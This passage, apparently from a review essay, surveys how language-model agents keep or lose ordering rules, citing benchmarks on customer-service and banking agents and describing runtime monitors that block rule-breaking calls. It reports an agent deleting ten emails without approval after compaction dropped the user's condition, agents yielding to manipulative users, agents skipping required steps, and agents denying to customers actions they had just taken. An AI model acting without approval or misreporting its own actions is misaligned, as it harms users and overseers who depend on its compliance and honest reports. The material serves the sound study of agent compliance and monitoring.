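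An agent based on a language model keeps its memory in its context, the text from which the model computes its next output. This text contains the instructions, the conversation, the agent's earlier tool calls (requests to other programs) and their results. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models customer service by such agents as a POMDP whose state includes the customer's private facts, which the agent can learn only by asking.

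As long as the context contains everything that has happened, the model's input is the entire history, so any policy is possible in principle. For example, the text "the customer gave consent for record A" stores the bit needed at the desk. But the theorems don't imply that training makes the agent use that bit.

*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) shows that training data can strongly affect whether an agent waits for an answer before acting. An agent commits a violation if it asks a customer for information or permission and, in the same turn, makes a tool call that requires the answer. A language model reviewed 800 conversations for each of four agents, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 118 of 120 sampled events. The base model committed violations in four conversations, and a model whose training included similar customer-service tasks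 committed none. Violations occurred in 98 of the 100 tasks, so nearly all came from the other two models, a teacher and a student trained on different tasks.

### What a context can lose

A model may also use its context less well as the context grows. *Slipstream* (2026) cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% in long contexts that still contained all the relevant information.

Agents that work for hours also run out of space in their context window. Many then use compaction, in which a language model writes a summary that replaces the earlier context. In the theory's terms, the summary is the new memory state. If two histories that require different actions lead to the same summary, the agent can no longer act correctly after both.

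*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which an agent lost the rule itself. A user asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed at first, but the compaction summary then omitted this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

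The theorems don't cover this kind of failure because they assume a fixed specification, and the memory only has to track what has happened. A language-model agent usually receives its specification as text in the same context as the history, so it can forget the specification as well as the history.

Rules seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real programming sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but these rules often exist only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes storing them separately from the summary.

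### Do language-model agents follow ordering rules?

A customer-service agent that must authenticate a user before opening an order faces the same task as the agent at the hub. If it serves several users, it also has to remember which of them have authenticated, as in the example of the desk with the two records.

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 663 tasks in areas such as banking and healthcare. A program containing the same rules as the agent's instructions determined which actions were permitted. A graph of prerequisites showed whether the agent had made every required check before acting, so an agent that skipped a check could not pass by guessing correctly. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and the other six models tested in all areas passed between 31% and 49%, though all seven are now far behind the best models.

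In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents followed the rules of a shop and an airline. The rules include "confirm the user's identity first" and restrictions on where a refund may go. In 17 additional tasks for each business, a simulated user tried to make the agent break the rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks without a violation when the agent had the rules only in its instructions.

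| Model | Shop | Airline | Shop, manipulative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 35.3% | 70.6% |

Newer models can do much better on simple ordering rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four open-weight models of moderate size in a simulated bank. Each model handled 156 cases in five set-ups, which differed in how it received information and whether anything checked its actions. A program scored the actions the agent carried out. The ordering rules required an identity check before disclosing information, a suitability check before an order and a screening before a transfer. In three set-ups, the models broke none of these rules in the 144 relevant episodes. When they had to search for the bank's manual instead of having it in their context, they broke a rule in 5 of 144 episodes.

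The results are very different for long procedures. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules in a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs and checked seven models on artificial tasks that required 2 to 50 tool calls. They scored six aspects of each procedure, such as choosing the right branch and making the right number of calls. Every model scored lowest on the overall order of calls, with pass rates from 11% to 69%.

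Two models were tested in both studies. Gemma-4-31B passed 29% of the ordering checks in the artificial tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 12%, but neither broke an ordering rule in three of the bank's set-ups. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since the bank's rules required an explicit check before a particular action, while the artificial procedures prescribed long sequences. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models take shortcuts when following the procedure becomes burdensome, for example by making several calls at once that should be made one after another. An agent that does this may fail an ordering check without having forgotten anything.

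Other tests suggest that agents often leave out steps. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 285 tasks based on procedural manuals. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent hadn't made a call that the rule required or referred to. An agent that opens an order without authenticating breaks the rule that authentication comes first, but the record of its actions doesn't show whether it forgot the rule, ignored it or wrongly believed that it had already complied.

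In CXBench, seven models completed 840 runs in regulated customer service. They achieved the right outcome in 69% of the runs, but also followed the required process in only 14%. Of the 466 runs with the right outcome and the wrong process, 137 broke at least one rule that a program could check, such as a rule about order or permissions. One ordering rule for insurance was broken in 47 runs. In most of the runs that broke no such rule, only a language model judge found a fault, for example in what the agent had told the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) also reports violations in 27% to 78% of apparently successful runs, but its figures don't separate violations of ordering rules from the many other kinds.

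None of these studies isolates memory, so the evidence on it is thin. A direct test would put the agent in the same final situation after two histories that require different actions, and vary the amount of text between the decisive event and the decision. One of Huyut's set-ups comes close to this by adding 80 harmless entries from the customer's past to the context. This raised the share of episodes with any violation from 9.6% to 11.1%, but caused no violations of the ordering rules.

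Training on the specification can make compliance more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward based mainly on the share of rules that its run satisfied. As with a reward machine, this reward depends on the whole run, which the agent has in its context. On two types of procedure not seen in training, the model's average compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and its share of correct answers rose from 8% to 46%.

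### Memory in a monitor

A designer can also keep the memory outside the agent. A runtime monitor tracks the specification, usually with an automaton, and blocks any action the agent proposes that would violate it. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced this idea to reinforcement learning under the name "shielding". Their shield uses a simplified model of the environment to compute in advance which actions could make a violation unavoidable, and lets the agent choose freely among the rest.

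The guarantee doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run complies with the specification so far, any tool call their monitor allows will keep it compliant. If the model proposes a forbidden call, the monitor makes it try again. After a limited number of attempts, the monitor replaces the call with an error message that changes nothing. With the monitor, all the agents in their tests complied in every task, including those with manipulative users. In the shop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed while complying also rose from 76.5% to 80.5%.

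A monitor can enforce only safety properties, since a run that has not yet satisfied a liveness property can still do so later. At the hub, a monitor can block every release before a check. With this monitor, an agent that always tries to release never breaks the rule, but it also never releases anything. If the agent chooses at random between checking and releasing, and chooses again whenever the monitor blocks it, it satisfies the full specification with probability 1. A memoryless agent could not achieve this without the monitor.

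The agent doesn't have to randomise if it observes whether the monitor has just blocked it, because that observation supplies the bit of information it lacks. It tries to release, checks whether the monitor blocks the release, and then tries again.

Blocking an action at the last moment works only if another permitted action is available. If chance can cause a violation, the monitor needs a model of the environment to look ahead and may have to be cautious. At the courier's junction, a monitor that rules out any risk of a crash forces the robot to park, even if it has delivered nothing yet. A monitor that sees only part of the state has the same problem as the agent and may need exponential memory to track where the agent could be.

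How a monitor responds to a violation also matters. Elkoussy and Perez compared two monitors. One blocks a call and warns the agent, but allows the call if the agent repeats it. The other ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The warning monitor raised compliance for five of the seven models, though it cannot guarantee it. For four models, the monitor that ends runs did worse than both the warning monitor and no monitor, because it ended runs that the agents could still have corrected.

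Some systems use a second language model as the monitor. In one of Huyut's set-ups, a copy of the agent's model reviewed each action and message. This reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4%, but it didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, probably because the reviewer miscounted days in the same way as the agent. Any monitor has to read the agent's actions as well as its messages, because in 26% of the violations Huyut examined, the agent denied to the customer an action it had just taken.
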